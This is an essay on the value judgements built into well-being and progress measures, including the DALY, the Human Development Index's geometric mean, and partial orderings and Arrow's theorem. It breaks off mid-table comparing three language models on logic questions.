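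Peters seems right that researchers lose no evidence by adding an "if". The correlation between commuting and life satisfaction is the same whether or not they call life satisfaction well-being. But a transport minister deciding whether to build a railway has to drop the "if", because she wants to know whether shorter commutes would make people better off. The "if" is useful because it makes clear that she is making a value judgement, but it doesn't help her make that judgement.

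Conditional claims also protect less against imposition than Peters suggests. If a statistics office publishes figures for only one definition, that definition is likely to guide policy, however carefully the office words its reports. Peters answers a similar worry by saying that scientists who study only an obscure conception of well-being may deserve moral criticism but can still be objective. Alexandrova uses "objectivity" more broadly, to include whether the public has reason to trust the choice of values.

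Peters also denies that mixed claims are a special problem. A psychologist who studies life satisfaction instead of happiness has decided which phenomenon deserves attention, and philosophers already knew that values help to set the research agenda. But this explains only her choice of topic, not what she calls it. Two teams could get the same results from the same life satisfaction questionnaire, and only one might report that it had measured well-being. That team has made a further judgement about what is good for people. Peters could accept this and advise the team to make its claim conditional, saying that if well-being consists in life satisfaction, then it has measured well-being.

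In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, Holroyd agrees with Peters that researchers should state their findings as conditionals, but he agrees with Alexandrova that this does not make the research value-free. He imagines an economist who finds that class predicts how much people save. She measures class by asking people which class they belong to. Unless she says "if class is defined this way, it predicts saving", other researchers might wrongly apply her result to class defined by occupation. Even with the conditional, Holroyd argues, her research is not value-free, because she chose that definition partly out of respect for how people see themselves.

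Peters replies to such arguments that we could treat the choice of definitions as coming before science begins. Holroyd finds this artificial, since scientists make the choice as part of their work. For someone using the results, knowing which definition the researchers chose, and why, matters more than settling where science begins.

### Testing a claim without sharing its values

Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, argue that defining a concept is different from finding out where it applies. If they are right, people with different values could agree on the evidence about well-being even if values help to define it. Their example is hypersegregation, a term that the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989 for cities where a minority is segregated in several ways at once. A city is hypersegregated if it scores at least 0.6 on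 four of five dimensions of segregation, each measured from 0 to 1.

One dimension is how unevenly a minority is spread across neighbourhoods. Researchers usually measure it with the dissimilarity index:

> *D* = ½ Σ |*xᵢ*/*X* − *yᵢ*/*Y*|

Here *xᵢ* is the number of minority residents in neighbourhood *i* and *X* is the number in the whole city, while *yᵢ* and *Y* are the corresponding numbers for white residents. Suppose a city has only two neighbourhoods, and the northern one contains 80 per cent of its Black residents and 10 per cent of its white residents. The shares differ by 0.7 in each neighbourhood, so *D* is half of 1.4, or 0.7. This means that 70 per cent of the Black residents would have to move for their distribution to match that of white residents.

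Massey and Denton's values affected the definition. They counted living close to the city centre as a form of segregation partly because minorities there often had the worst housing. But someone who saw nothing wrong with segregation would still calculate 0.7. Using the 2000 census, two other sociologists found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none. According to Risjord and colleagues, researchers do not need to consult the values behind the concept when measuring segregation. If those values changed the result, they would only make it less reliable.

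Lewens (2025) gives another example in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Public Health England at first counted everyone who died after a positive test as a Covid death, but later counted only those who died within 28 days of the test. Officials had adopted the wider definition because they thought overcounting was safer than undercounting, but anyone could apply either definition to the records without sharing that view.

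Lewens adds that values can be part of the evidence when scientists are deciding which definition to use. In 2012, a group of conservation biologists asked which definition of a species would best protect biodiversity. If biologists treat every small, isolated population as a separate species, conservationists may not let neighbouring populations interbreed, and each may suffer from inbreeding. If biologists treat very different populations as one species, conservationists may cross animals whose offspring are poorly adapted to either parent's environment. The group's conclusion depended on the value of conserving biodiversity as well as on these biological facts.

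Well-being is harder to measure than segregation because researchers have no widely accepted formula for it. They usually ask people questions and then have to establish whether the answers measure well-being at all.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call an attribute they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, a "construct". A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is said to measure. Researchers can't compare the results of a well-being questionnaire directly with well-being itself. In 1955 the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers instead check whether a test's scores follow the patterns they would expect if the test worked. For example, scores on a good test of well-being should generally fall after a bereavement and stay fairly steady when little changes in a person's life. They should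 also correlate more strongly with other measures of well-being than with measures of something else.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, published by Ed Diener and his colleagues in 1985, is a widely used questionnaire. People rate their agreement with five statements about their lives, each from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019) examines the original evidence, including a first study in which Diener's team compared the scale with two single questions that also asked people to rate their lives. It reports correlations between 0.62 and 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so scores on one measure account for about 38% to 46% of the variation in the other.

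The questionnaires may agree partly because they share an error, since people who like to present themselves favourably might give high ratings on all of them. Diener's team checked for this with a test of the tendency to give socially desirable answers, and found almost no correlation (0.02). Replication Index objects that this test measures agreeableness and conscientiousness instead, so the result doesn't rule out the error. The team also had trained interviewers rate the well-being of 53 elderly people. This is a better check because it doesn't depend on another questionnaire, but the interviewers still relied largely on what the same people told them.

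In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova approves of the theory behind validation, which is to check a scale against everything we know about well-being. But she objects that in practice psychologists check questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, and leave out philosophical arguments about what well-being is because they consider such arguments unscientific. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron likewise accuse well-being researchers of avoiding theory and relying on a narrow set of statistical tests.

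Checks of this kind can't detect the adjustment to oppression that Mills described. A woman who has learned to be content without work or friends of her own choosing may give high ratings on every life-satisfaction questionnaire, so her scores will be consistent. Whether she is doing well depends on whether well-being is satisfaction or something more, and better correlations won't settle that. Psychologists could reply that they claim to measure only satisfaction, which is a good defence as long as neither they nor the officials who use their results call it well-being.

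Alexandrova also considers an objection to measuring well-being. Well-being may be like a stew, in which more of a good ingredient doesn't always improve the result. If the right mixture of friendship, achievement and pleasure differs from person to person, no single scoring rule will suit everyone. She accepts this for a person's well-being as a whole, but thinks measures for particular groups are more promising. Refugee children without their parents differ in many ways, but they all need safety, food and care, so we can tell that those who lack these things are doing very badly.

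Governments now rely on such measures. Close to 90 per cent of the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collect data on life satisfaction. The OECD's guidelines (2025) define subjective well-being as how people evaluate their lives, how they feel, and "eudaimonia", which covers things like a sense of purpose. Statisticians who report all three separately don't have to decide which one is well-being.

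### The disability-adjusted life year

Health researchers often need a single number, because they want to compare diseases that kill with diseases that disable. The best-known measure is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which researchers developed in the early 1990s for the Global Burden of Disease study. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

> DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

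To find the years of life lost, researchers multiply the number of deaths at each age by the number of years that people of that age could have expected to live. To find the years lived with disability, they multiply the number of people with a condition by the time they spend with it and by a severity weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The sum of the two is the number of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). "Smoking causes more DALYs than road accidents" is therefore partly factual and partly evaluative, because it depends on counts of deaths and illnesses and also on how bad conditions such as blindness are compared with death, which is not only a matter of fact.

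In the 1990s, panels of health professionals set the weights by judging trade-offs between helping different groups of patients. For the study's 2010 edition, researchers instead surveyed the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and online. They described two people with different health problems in simple words and asked which was healthier. The more respondents agree, the further apart in severity the two conditions probably are.

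These answers rank the conditions but don't place them on a scale from full health to death. The online survey therefore also asked some people which of two health programmes produced the greater health benefit. For instance, one programme would save 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness, and the other would save a larger number from a lifelong but non-fatal one.

The new method changed some weights a lot. The weight for blindness, for example, fell from about 0.6 to 0.195. Such a change could affect the choice of a health ministry that can afford only one of two programmes. Eye surgery would save 1,000 people from ten years of blindness each. Vaccination would prevent the deaths of 50 children, each of whom would otherwise lose 80 years of life, so it would avert 50 × 80 = 4,000 DALYs. Surgery would avert 1,000 × 10 × 0.6 = 6,000 DALYs under the old weight, but only 1,950 under the new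 one. The ranking reverses at a weight of 0.4, even though the programmes themselves are the same.

Earlier editions also made two other value judgements. *Age-weighting* counted a year of life in early adulthood for more than a year in childhood or old age, so that a year at 25 counted for about 1.5 and a year at 70 for about 0.7. *Discounting* reduced the value of future years by 3 per cent a year. The 2010 edition dropped both. Without age-weighting, discounting alone would reverse the order of the two programmes again, because most of the years that vaccination saves are far in the future:

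| Weight for blindness | Discount rate | DALYs averted by surgery | DALYs averted by vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.195 | None | 1,950 | 4,000 |
| 0.195 | 3% a year | 1,685 | 1,515 |

The study's researchers presented the 2010 changes as making the DALY a simpler measure of lost health rather than lost welfare. This is one reason the surveys asked who was healthier and not whose life was better. But counting every year equally is also a value judgement, and some people would reject it because they think the young, or parents with small children, should have priority. Even judging who is "healthier overall" requires deciding how much pain matters compared with, say, losing the use of a hand. Alexandrova reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that public values, rather than private well-being, should determine how we combine the dimensions of health.

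The 2023 edition, published in October 2025, still uses neither age-weighting nor discounting. It applies the same life expectancies everywhere, based on the lowest death rates observed at each age, so a child's death counts for as much in a poor country as in a rich one. Its severity weights are also the same everywhere. They come from the surveys for the 2010 edition and a later round in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, which together covered about 60,000 people.

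For the later round, the researchers rewrote some of the descriptions, and the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215. The new wording gave people a fuller idea of how the same condition affects someone's life, so the higher weight is probably better. But such a large increase suggests that the other weights may also depend heavily on how the researchers described the conditions.

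The study does quite well by Alexandrova's first rule, since it publishes its weights and the methods behind them. It does less well on consultation. The surveys reached many ordinary people, but they included no question about whether future years should count for less, and people who live with the conditions had no special role. Patients often rate their own condition as less severe than healthy people imagine. If blind people set the weight for blindness, it might well be lower, which would better reflect how they see their own lives but would also make preventing blindness look less worthwhile.

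## How are gains in one respect weighed against losses in another?

Health researchers can add death and disability together in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), but no common unit covers everything people value in a country. If life expectancy rises by two years while average income falls by a tenth, we can't subtract one change from the other. Statisticians who want an overall measure usually build a composite index, a single number made by rescaling, weighting and combining several measurements.

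### Building a composite index

Before weighing gains against losses, the makers of an index have to choose what to measure. In 2010 *Newsweek* ranked the "World's Best Countries" by combining figures on test scores, murder rates, stock markets and much else, and put Finland first. Australia came fourth, but the Australian economist Martin Ravallion (2011) wrote in *Mashup Indices of Development* that he had little idea what that meant. He contrasts such rankings with gross domestic product (GDP), which also adds up very different things. Statisticians weight the goods in GDP by their market prices, and economists have a theory of when prices are defensible weights. The makers of what Ravallion calls a "mashup index" have little theory to guide them, so they are largely free to include and weight whatever they like.

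To rescale a measurement, they choose a minimum and a maximum and work out how far along that range a country has got:

> score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The range chosen for each measurement affects how much it counts. If the scale for life expectancy runs from 25 to 85 years, an extra year adds 1/60 to the score. If it runs from 40 to 90, an extra year adds 1/50, so it counts for 20 per cent more in a simple average, even though the weights are the same.

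The weights are often equal, which can seem neutral. The Multidimensional Poverty Index, introduced in the UN's 2010 *Human Development Report*, gives one third of the weight each to health, education and living standards. Health has two indicators, so one of them, the death of a child, counts for one sixth. Living standards have six, so each counts for one eighteenth. Ravallion points out that preventing a child's death therefore counts as much as relieving a household of three deprivations, namely a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and having no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car.

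The makers also need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a country scored 0.58 for health, education and income in 1995. By 2025 its health and income had improved but its schools had collapsed:

| Year | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2025 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.545 |

The country has progressed when measured by the arithmetic mean of the three scores (their sum divided by three), but has gone backwards when measured by the geometric mean (the cube root of their product).

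The rules differ in how large a gain is needed to make up for a loss. With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in one score always cancels a loss of 0.1 in another. The gain needed under the geometric mean depends on the proportion lost. If education fell further, from 0.3 to 0.2, it would lose a third of its value, and income would have to rise by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, to make up for it. Choosing the geometric mean therefore gives more weight to a country's lowest score. Both rules are mathematically valid, and we could not decide which to use by collecting more data about the country.

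Changing the weights can also reverse the result. If we kept the arithmetic mean but moved 3.3 percentage points of weight from health to education, 1995 and 2025 would tie, and moving any more would put 1995 ahead.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq led the work with a group of scholars that included Amartya Sen. They wanted the index to rival income per person as the standard measure of development. Ul Haq complained that a measure in which a gun counts several hundred times more than a bottle of milk is a poor guide to human progress. Sen proposed judging development by people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to choose between different kinds of life.

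The index combines scores for health, education and income. In 2010 the UNDP changed the way it combines them:

> Before 2010: HDI = (health + education + income) / 3
>
> From 2010: HDI = ∛(health × education × income)

The health score is life expectancy at birth, *L*, rescaled as above. The income score uses the logarithm of average income, *Y*:

> income score = ln(*Y*/*Y*ₘᵢₙ) / ln(*Y*ₘₐₓ/*Y*ₘᵢₙ)

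Because of the logarithm, doubling an income of $1,000 adds as much to the score as doubling an income of $20,000. UNDP uses the logarithm on the grounds that each extra dollar does less to expand people's capabilities as they get richer.

In *Measuring Wellbeing*, Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) explain the change on behalf of the office that produces the report. Under the old formula, a country's priorities did not depend on how well it was already doing in each dimension. They argue that people need at least a basic level of each capability to benefit from the others, since schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. They also point out that multiplying every country's score in a dimension by the same constant does not change the rankings by geometric mean. The rankings therefore no longer depend on the arbitrary choice of maximum values, provided no country exceeds them. But the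 minimum values become much more important, because a country that falls to the minimum in one dimension has an index of zero.

Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, describes a country that scores 0.5 for health and 0.4 and 0 for the other two dimensions. If its health score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. UNDP had recommended switching to the geometric mean partly on the ground that changes in any dimension should not go unnoticed.

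### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines income with life expectancy has a trade-off rate, which is how much income could replace one year of life expectancy without changing the score. UNDP did not choose this rate directly, but we can derive it from the formula for its index.

The HDI stays the same if its logarithm does, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so it is easiest to work with that. For small changes:

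- Each extra year of life expectancy adds 1 / [3(*L* − *L*ₘᵢₙ)] to the logarithm of the HDI.
- Each extra dollar of income adds 1 / [3*Y* ln(*Y*/*Y*ₘᵢₙ)].

Dividing the effect of a year by the effect of a dollar gives the number of dollars that a year is worth:

> trade-off rate = *Y* ln(*Y*/*Y*ₘᵢₙ) / (*L* − *L*ₘᵢₙ)

Education has dropped out, and so have the maximum values.

The 2010 report set minimums of 20 years for life expectancy and $163 for income. Zimbabwe had an average income of $176 and a life expectancy of about 47 years, so a year of life there was worth 176 × ln(176/163) / (47 − 20), or about $0.50. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, gives $0.51, a difference small enough to come from rounding the incomes to the nearest dollar. He puts the figure for the richest countries at about $9,000.

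Under the arithmetic mean, the rate would be:

> trade-off rate = *Y* ln(*Y*ₘₐₓ/*Y*ₘᵢₙ) / (*L*ₘₐₓ − *L*ₘᵢₙ)

Everything here except *Y* is fixed, so a year of life is worth the same share of income everywhere. With the 2010 maximum values of 83.2 years and $108,211, that share is about 10.3 per cent. The table compares Zimbabwe with an imaginary rich country:

| | Zimbabwe | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
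| Average income | $176 | $80,000 |
| Life expectancy | 47 | 76 |
| A year of life, arithmetic mean | $18 | $8,230 |
| A year of life, geometric mean | $0.50 | $8,850 |

The new rate equals the old one multiplied by the country's income score and divided by its health score. Most countries scored lower on income than on health, so the switch reduced the amount of income treated as equal to a year of life. Ravallion found this reduction in all but eight of the 169 countries in the index.

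### The dispute over the 2010 formula

Ravallion, who directed research at the World Bank, first criticised the new formula for the Human Development Index (HDI) in November 2010, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. His main complaint was that it had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries, and that most users would not realise it. If Zimbabwe adopted a policy that raised income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year, its HDI would go up. A poor country whose health system collapsed could still record an improvement if its economy grew a little. Ravallion also calculated that Zimbabwe, which had the lowest HDI, would need a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the second-lowest country if nothing else changed.

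Zimbabwe was an extreme case because its income was so close to the minimum. In the next lowest country, Liberia, a year of life was worth $5.51, or 1.7 per cent of average income, still far below the figure of about 10 per cent in rich countries.

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UN report office, replied that deriving such prices from the index misreads it. The HDI measures capabilities, he wrote, not welfare or what a society should pay for anything. In rich countries extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities, so a year of life is bound to look expensive there in dollars. He also thought that a country should care most about the dimension in which it is doing worst. For example, after an HIV epidemic it should give health more priority than before, and the old formula did not allow for this.

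Ravallion replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that a trade-off rate is just the ratio of two weights, so anyone assessing an index needs to know it. He added that Rodríguez could hardly dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant after criticising the old index for its constant trade-offs. Ravallion agreed that these constant trade-offs were dubious, but said that UNDP could have fixed the formula in another way. He favoured a type of index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty, in which each score has diminishing returns but the results are added instead of multiplied. For instance, the index could average the square roots of the three scores, so that a very low income would not reduce the value of living longer.

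Because the index uses the logarithm of income, a year of life in the richest country would be worth about 460 times as much as in the poorest under the arithmetic mean, which is the ratio of their incomes. Under the new formula, the highest value of a year of life was over 17,000 times the lowest. So the logarithm explains a large gap, as Rodríguez said, but the switch to multiplication made it almost 40 times larger. In Zimbabwe, the switch reduced what an extra year of life added to the index to about a third of what it would have been, and made an extra dollar count for about twelve times as much.

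Rodríguez's appeal to capabilities doesn't make the Zimbabwean figure much easier to accept. The figure would then mean that 52 cents expands people's opportunities by more than a year of life does, although a person who dies a year sooner loses every opportunity she would have had in that year. His epidemic example also doesn't fit Zimbabwe well. The country had the fourth lowest life expectancy in the world, but its income score was even further behind, so the new formula gave health a low priority.

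A better defence would be that $163 is close to what people need to survive, so small gains in income are vital. Klugman and Kovacevic do describe the minimum values as subsistence levels. But according to Anand, $163 was Zimbabwe's average income in 2008, and official figures in very poor countries miss much of what people grow and make for themselves. Using $100 instead, with everything else the same, would raise the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe from $0.50 to about $3.70.

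Anand wants UNDP to return to the arithmetic mean, so that an extra year of life adds the same number of points to the index in every country. The dollar value of that year would still differ, at $18 in Zimbabwe and $8,230 in the rich country. No formula can make a year of life add the same amount to the index everywhere, make a dollar count for more among the poor, and give a year the same dollar value in all countries. A low dollar value in a poor country is therefore not a fault in itself. The stronger objection is that, under the formula Anand wants to replace, a year was valued at under 0.3 per cent of income in Zimbabwe and around 10 per cent in rich countries.

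Both sides argued mainly about trade-offs, but most people use the HDI to see how countries rank. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, compared the two kinds of index and found that Chakravarty's clearly had more sensible trade-offs but the HDI gave more sensible rankings, which he called a paradox. To resolve it, he identified the assumptions behind each method that caused the odd results and showed how to build an index without them, using the public's views on what the trade-offs should be.

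Zambrano judged the rankings by how well they fit Sen's idea of capabilities, so someone with another view of development might prefer different ones. His earlier paper for the UN report office, *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, also found that the methods mostly agree on how countries rank. People in countries with higher incomes also tend to live longer and have more schooling, so it matters little how an index weighs these against each other. But broad agreement can hide large differences for particular countries. Ravallion mentions two versions of the World Bank's ease of doing business index whose results were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), although one country fell from about 50th place to 80th.

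### The present formula

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) keep the geometric mean, with these bounds:

| Measurement | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected schooling for a child starting school | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| National income per person, in 2021 dollars adjusted for local prices | $100 | $75,000 |

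The education score is the arithmetic mean of two rescaled figures, one for adults' schooling and one for children's, so a high figure for children can fully offset a low one for adults. UNDP's reason for allowing this is that many poor countries have adults with little education but are trying hard to get every child into school.

UNDP's worked example is Benin, which scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, giving an HDI of 0.515. At Benin's average income of $3,806 and life expectancy of 60.8 years, one more year of life offsets a loss of about $340, or 8.9 per cent of income. That is much less startling than the 2010 figure for Zimbabwe. In *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018) calculated similar rates from the 2016 method. A year of life was worth 9.3 per cent of income in Austria and 6.2 per cent in Haiti. They were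 more troubled by the rate for schooling. If adults in Senegal had one more year of schooling on average, the country could lose 23 per cent of its income and keep the same HDI.

Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the index. In the nine countries above that ceiling in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, no amount of extra income could make up for a slight fall in life expectancy. It is odd for the rate at which income trades off against life expectancy to jump at exactly $75,000, even if this treatment is right for very rich countries.

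The combining rule also affects current comparisons. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) ranks Brunei and Kazakhstan equal 60th, with an HDI of 0.837. Brunei's average income is more than twice as high and its people live about a year longer, but adults in Kazakhstan average 12.5 years of schooling, compared with 9.3 in Brunei. If UNDP still used the arithmetic mean with these bounds, Brunei would score about 0.847 and Kazakhstan about 0.836.

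### Publishing the measurements separately

Ravallion doubts that mashup indices add much to a "dashboard", a set of separate measurements with no total. A dashboard for the imaginary country would show that health and income had improved since 1995 and that education had got much worse. Nobody would have to decide how much schooling a year of life is worth, and there would be no rising total to obscure the decline in education.

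A dashboard is enough when one state dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If health, education and income had all risen, every index that counts each of them as good would rank 2025 above 1995, whatever its weights. People who disagree about the value of schooling could still agree that the country had improved in the respects measured. But one of the actual scores fell, so they could not reach that agreement from the scores alone.

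The makers of a dashboard still have to decide which indicators to include. The World Bank publishes hundreds of development indicators, more than most people can keep in mind. If a government isn't judged on an agreed total, its ministers can also cite only the figures that improved. An index makes this harder if its makers fix the weights before the results come in.

A single number also gets attention. Klugman and Kovacevic credit the HDI's simplicity with spreading the message that development is about much more than growth. In their example, Saudi Arabia's income per person was about $2,000 higher than the Czech Republic's, but its HDI was much lower because Czechs lived longer and could expect more years of schooling. Separate figures for income, lifespan and schooling would have shown the same contrast, though perhaps fewer people would have looked at them.

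Ghislandi and his colleagues propose to avoid the problem by measuring only length of life. Their Human Life Indicator is the geometric mean of people's ages at death, so it needs no exchange rate between life and income. But it counts education and income as progress only if they lengthen lives, which is itself a strong view about what matters. The indicator correlates strongly with the HDI across countries (0.93), but this is little help in judging a particular country that has gained in health and lost in schooling. The geometric mean also brings back a trade-off between people. If one person dies at 10 and another at 70, the indicator is about 26, but if both die at 40 it is 40, although the total years lived are the same. Many people would agree that an early death is especially bad, but the data do not show how much worse it is.

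UNDP publishes the separate figures next to the index, so readers can check what makes up a country's total. It could also publish the trade-off rates, as Ravallion wanted, and say how much the weights would have to change to alter a ranking. Ravallion quotes a warning by Eric Marlier and Anthony Atkinson that adopting an index "may conceal the resolution of what is at heart a political problem." Publishing the rates would at least show people how the index's makers had resolved that problem.

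When the measurements on a dashboard conflict, readers have to weigh them themselves. A finance minister who can fund either clinics or schools can't leave the question open, because whichever she funds, she acts as if the gain were worth more than what she gave up. A historian comparing 1995 with 2025 is under less pressure to decide, and might conclude that neither year was better and that they were not equally good either. An index can't give that result, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

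## What if the dimensions cannot be put on one scale?

The historian comparing 1995 with 2025 needs a method that can leave some pairs unranked. The simplest is to rank one state above another only when the first dominates the second. This method rests on Strong Pareto, the principle that whatever dominates another thing is better overall. Hedden and Muñoz defend this principle in *Dimensions of Value*.

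The principle can look false when people want a moderate amount of something. More salt, for example, improves a soup only up to a point. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, would keep the principle and redefine the dimension as closeness to the ideal amount.

Dominance needs no weights, but it ranks few pairs of states because a state that is behind on even one dimension cannot dominate. Suppose each of two states is equally likely to be ahead on any dimension, regardless of the others. The chance that one dominates the other is then 1/2 with two dimensions, 1/4 with three and 1/512 with ten. Real dimensions often rise together, which makes dominance more common than this.

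### Agreeing on a range of weights

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits. Suppose version 1 of a translation program scores 60 for accuracy and 80 for fluency, while version 2 scores 80 and 70. If accuracy has weight *w* and fluency has the rest, the totals are:

> version 1: 60*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 20*w*
>
> version 2: 80*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 + 10*w*

Version 2 has the higher total if *w* is more than one third. People whose weights fall between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore agree that version 2 is better, though its lead grows from 2 points at 0.4 to 11 at 0.7. If their weights range from 0.2 to 0.7, they disagree about which version is better, because version 1 leads by 4 points at 0.2. The lead changes steadily with the weight, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

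Amartya Sen developed this idea into a general method. He ranked one thing above another only if every acceptable way of weighing the dimensions did so, and left other pairs unranked, which produces a partial ordering. For example, suppose a version 3 scores 70 for accuracy and 90 for fluency. With weights from 0.4 to 0.7, versions 2 and 3 both rank above version 1, but neither ranks above the other. The makers could truthfully call either one an improvement on version 1 without knowing which is best.

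The wider the range of acceptable weights, the fewer pairs this method ranks. If every weight between 0 and 1 is acceptable, it ranks only the pairs in which one version dominates the other. Setting the limits of the range is still a value judgement, but more people can accept a range than an exact weight.

A range can represent disagreement between people, but one person may also be unable to narrow it. D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue in *Multidimensional adjectives* that a concept's dimensions can often be combined in several admissible ways, so comparisons are often vague. Other philosophers think some comparisons fail for a deeper reason.

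### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Fifty years ago, in a hypothetical village, everyone knew their neighbours, but parents largely decided whom their children married. Today people there live as they please, and many are lonely. Someone might know all this and still be unable to call either state better. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to argue that this does not make the two states equally good.

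Suppose today's village gets a new bus shelter, which makes it slightly better. If the old village and today's village were equally good before the shelter was added, today's village would now be better than the old one. But a bus shelter doesn't seem enough to settle which village is better. So the two were not equally good.

Some philosophers conclude that the two states are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks that they may be comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors from the talentless one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the one before. Chang argues that such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.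 Critics object that this resembles the fallacy of concluding that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

Philosophers such as John Broome explain these cases by saying that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. In the translation program, if the weight on accuracy can be anything from 0.2 to 0.7, neither version 1 nor version 2 is clearly better. If version 2's fluency improves from 70 to 71, version 2 is better only when that weight is above about 0.31, so neither is clearly better even then. Yet for every exact weight, either one version is better or they are equally good. The small-improvement argument therefore shows that the two are not *clearly* equally good, but the reason could be that nothing fixes an exact weight.

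If the old village and today's are incomparable or on a par, the claims that the village has made progress and that it has gone backwards are both false. If "better" is vague, neither claim is clearly true or false. A village council that adopted more exact weights would then be making "better" more precise, not getting the facts wrong.

### Progress without a complete ranking

The philosopher Dan Egonsson worried that anyone who believes in incomparable moral values will probably have to give up overall judgements of moral progress. Andersson, in *Jumping the Hurdles of Moral Progress*, thinks the problem is less serious. A mixture of gains and losses does not by itself make two states incomparable. A badminton player may improve, injure a tendon and recover, but we can still compare her skill now with her skill when she started. We also don't need a common unit to say that there has been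 progress, since we only need to know that the later state is better, not by how much.

Andersson says that if two states are incomparable with respect to freedom, either there has been no progress in freedom or it is indeterminate whether there has. We can still ask a more specific question, such as whether people have gained personal freedom. He relies here on Chang's view that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. But the more specific question may not be the one we wanted answered. For example, a government accused of reducing freedom could respond by naming whichever freedoms had grown.

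Andersson finds a case from Rønnow-Rasmussen harder to answer. You could spend your salary on an expensive hobby, which would be good for you, or give some of it to charity, which would be good but not necessarily good for you. The hobby is better if you judge by what is good for you, and the gift is better if you judge by what is good, so choosing either standard decides the result in advance. There may be no more basic standard that would allow an unbiased comparison. Andersson accepts that it would miss the point to reply that there has been no progress. He concludes that the difficulty is one for ethics in general, not for the idea of progress in particular. He may be right, but that doesn't tell us whether a society that became more generous and less comfortable has improved overall.

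Kitcher makes only local comparisons, between stages of a connected history. His view therefore allows a great deal of incomparability, since two distant societies need not be rankable against each other. Andersson cites him to support the point that people can keep making progress even if the present is incomparable with some earlier state.

However, local comparisons can sometimes support an overall one. If each practice is better than the last by the same standard, the latest must be better than the earliest. But if people judge each change by the problems of their own day, the standard keeps changing, and the steps may not add up to an overall gain. A can be better than B, and B better than C, by one standard, while C is better than A by another.

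Local comparisons can also miss a decline. Suppose that people accept weights from 0.2 to 0.7 on the first of two dimensions, and that a society moves through three states:

| State | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 60 | 80 |
| Middle | 80 | 70 |
| Latest | 58 | 79 |

Neither step is clearly a loss, because some acceptable weights favour the change and others oppose it. But the latest state is worse than the earliest on both dimensions. Each change could have solved a pressing problem while undoing earlier achievements. We have to compare the latest state with the earliest, as well as with the one it replaced, to notice the overall loss.

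### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Weighted totals need scores on a common scale, but sometimes we know only the order in which each criterion ranks things. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' rankings, and it applies equally to criteria. In the terms used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, he began with properties that we might want a method to have and asked which methods have them. For criteria, the properties are:

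- The result ranks every pair, allowing ties, and contains no cycles.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every criterion puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank A and B, and not on how they rank anything else.
- No single criterion always determines the overall ranking.

Arrow proved that no method has all five properties if there are at least two criteria and at least three things to rank.

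A natural method is to put A above B if more criteria favour A than favour B. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how this can go wrong, using three older language models that answered multiple-choice questions on formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
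| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

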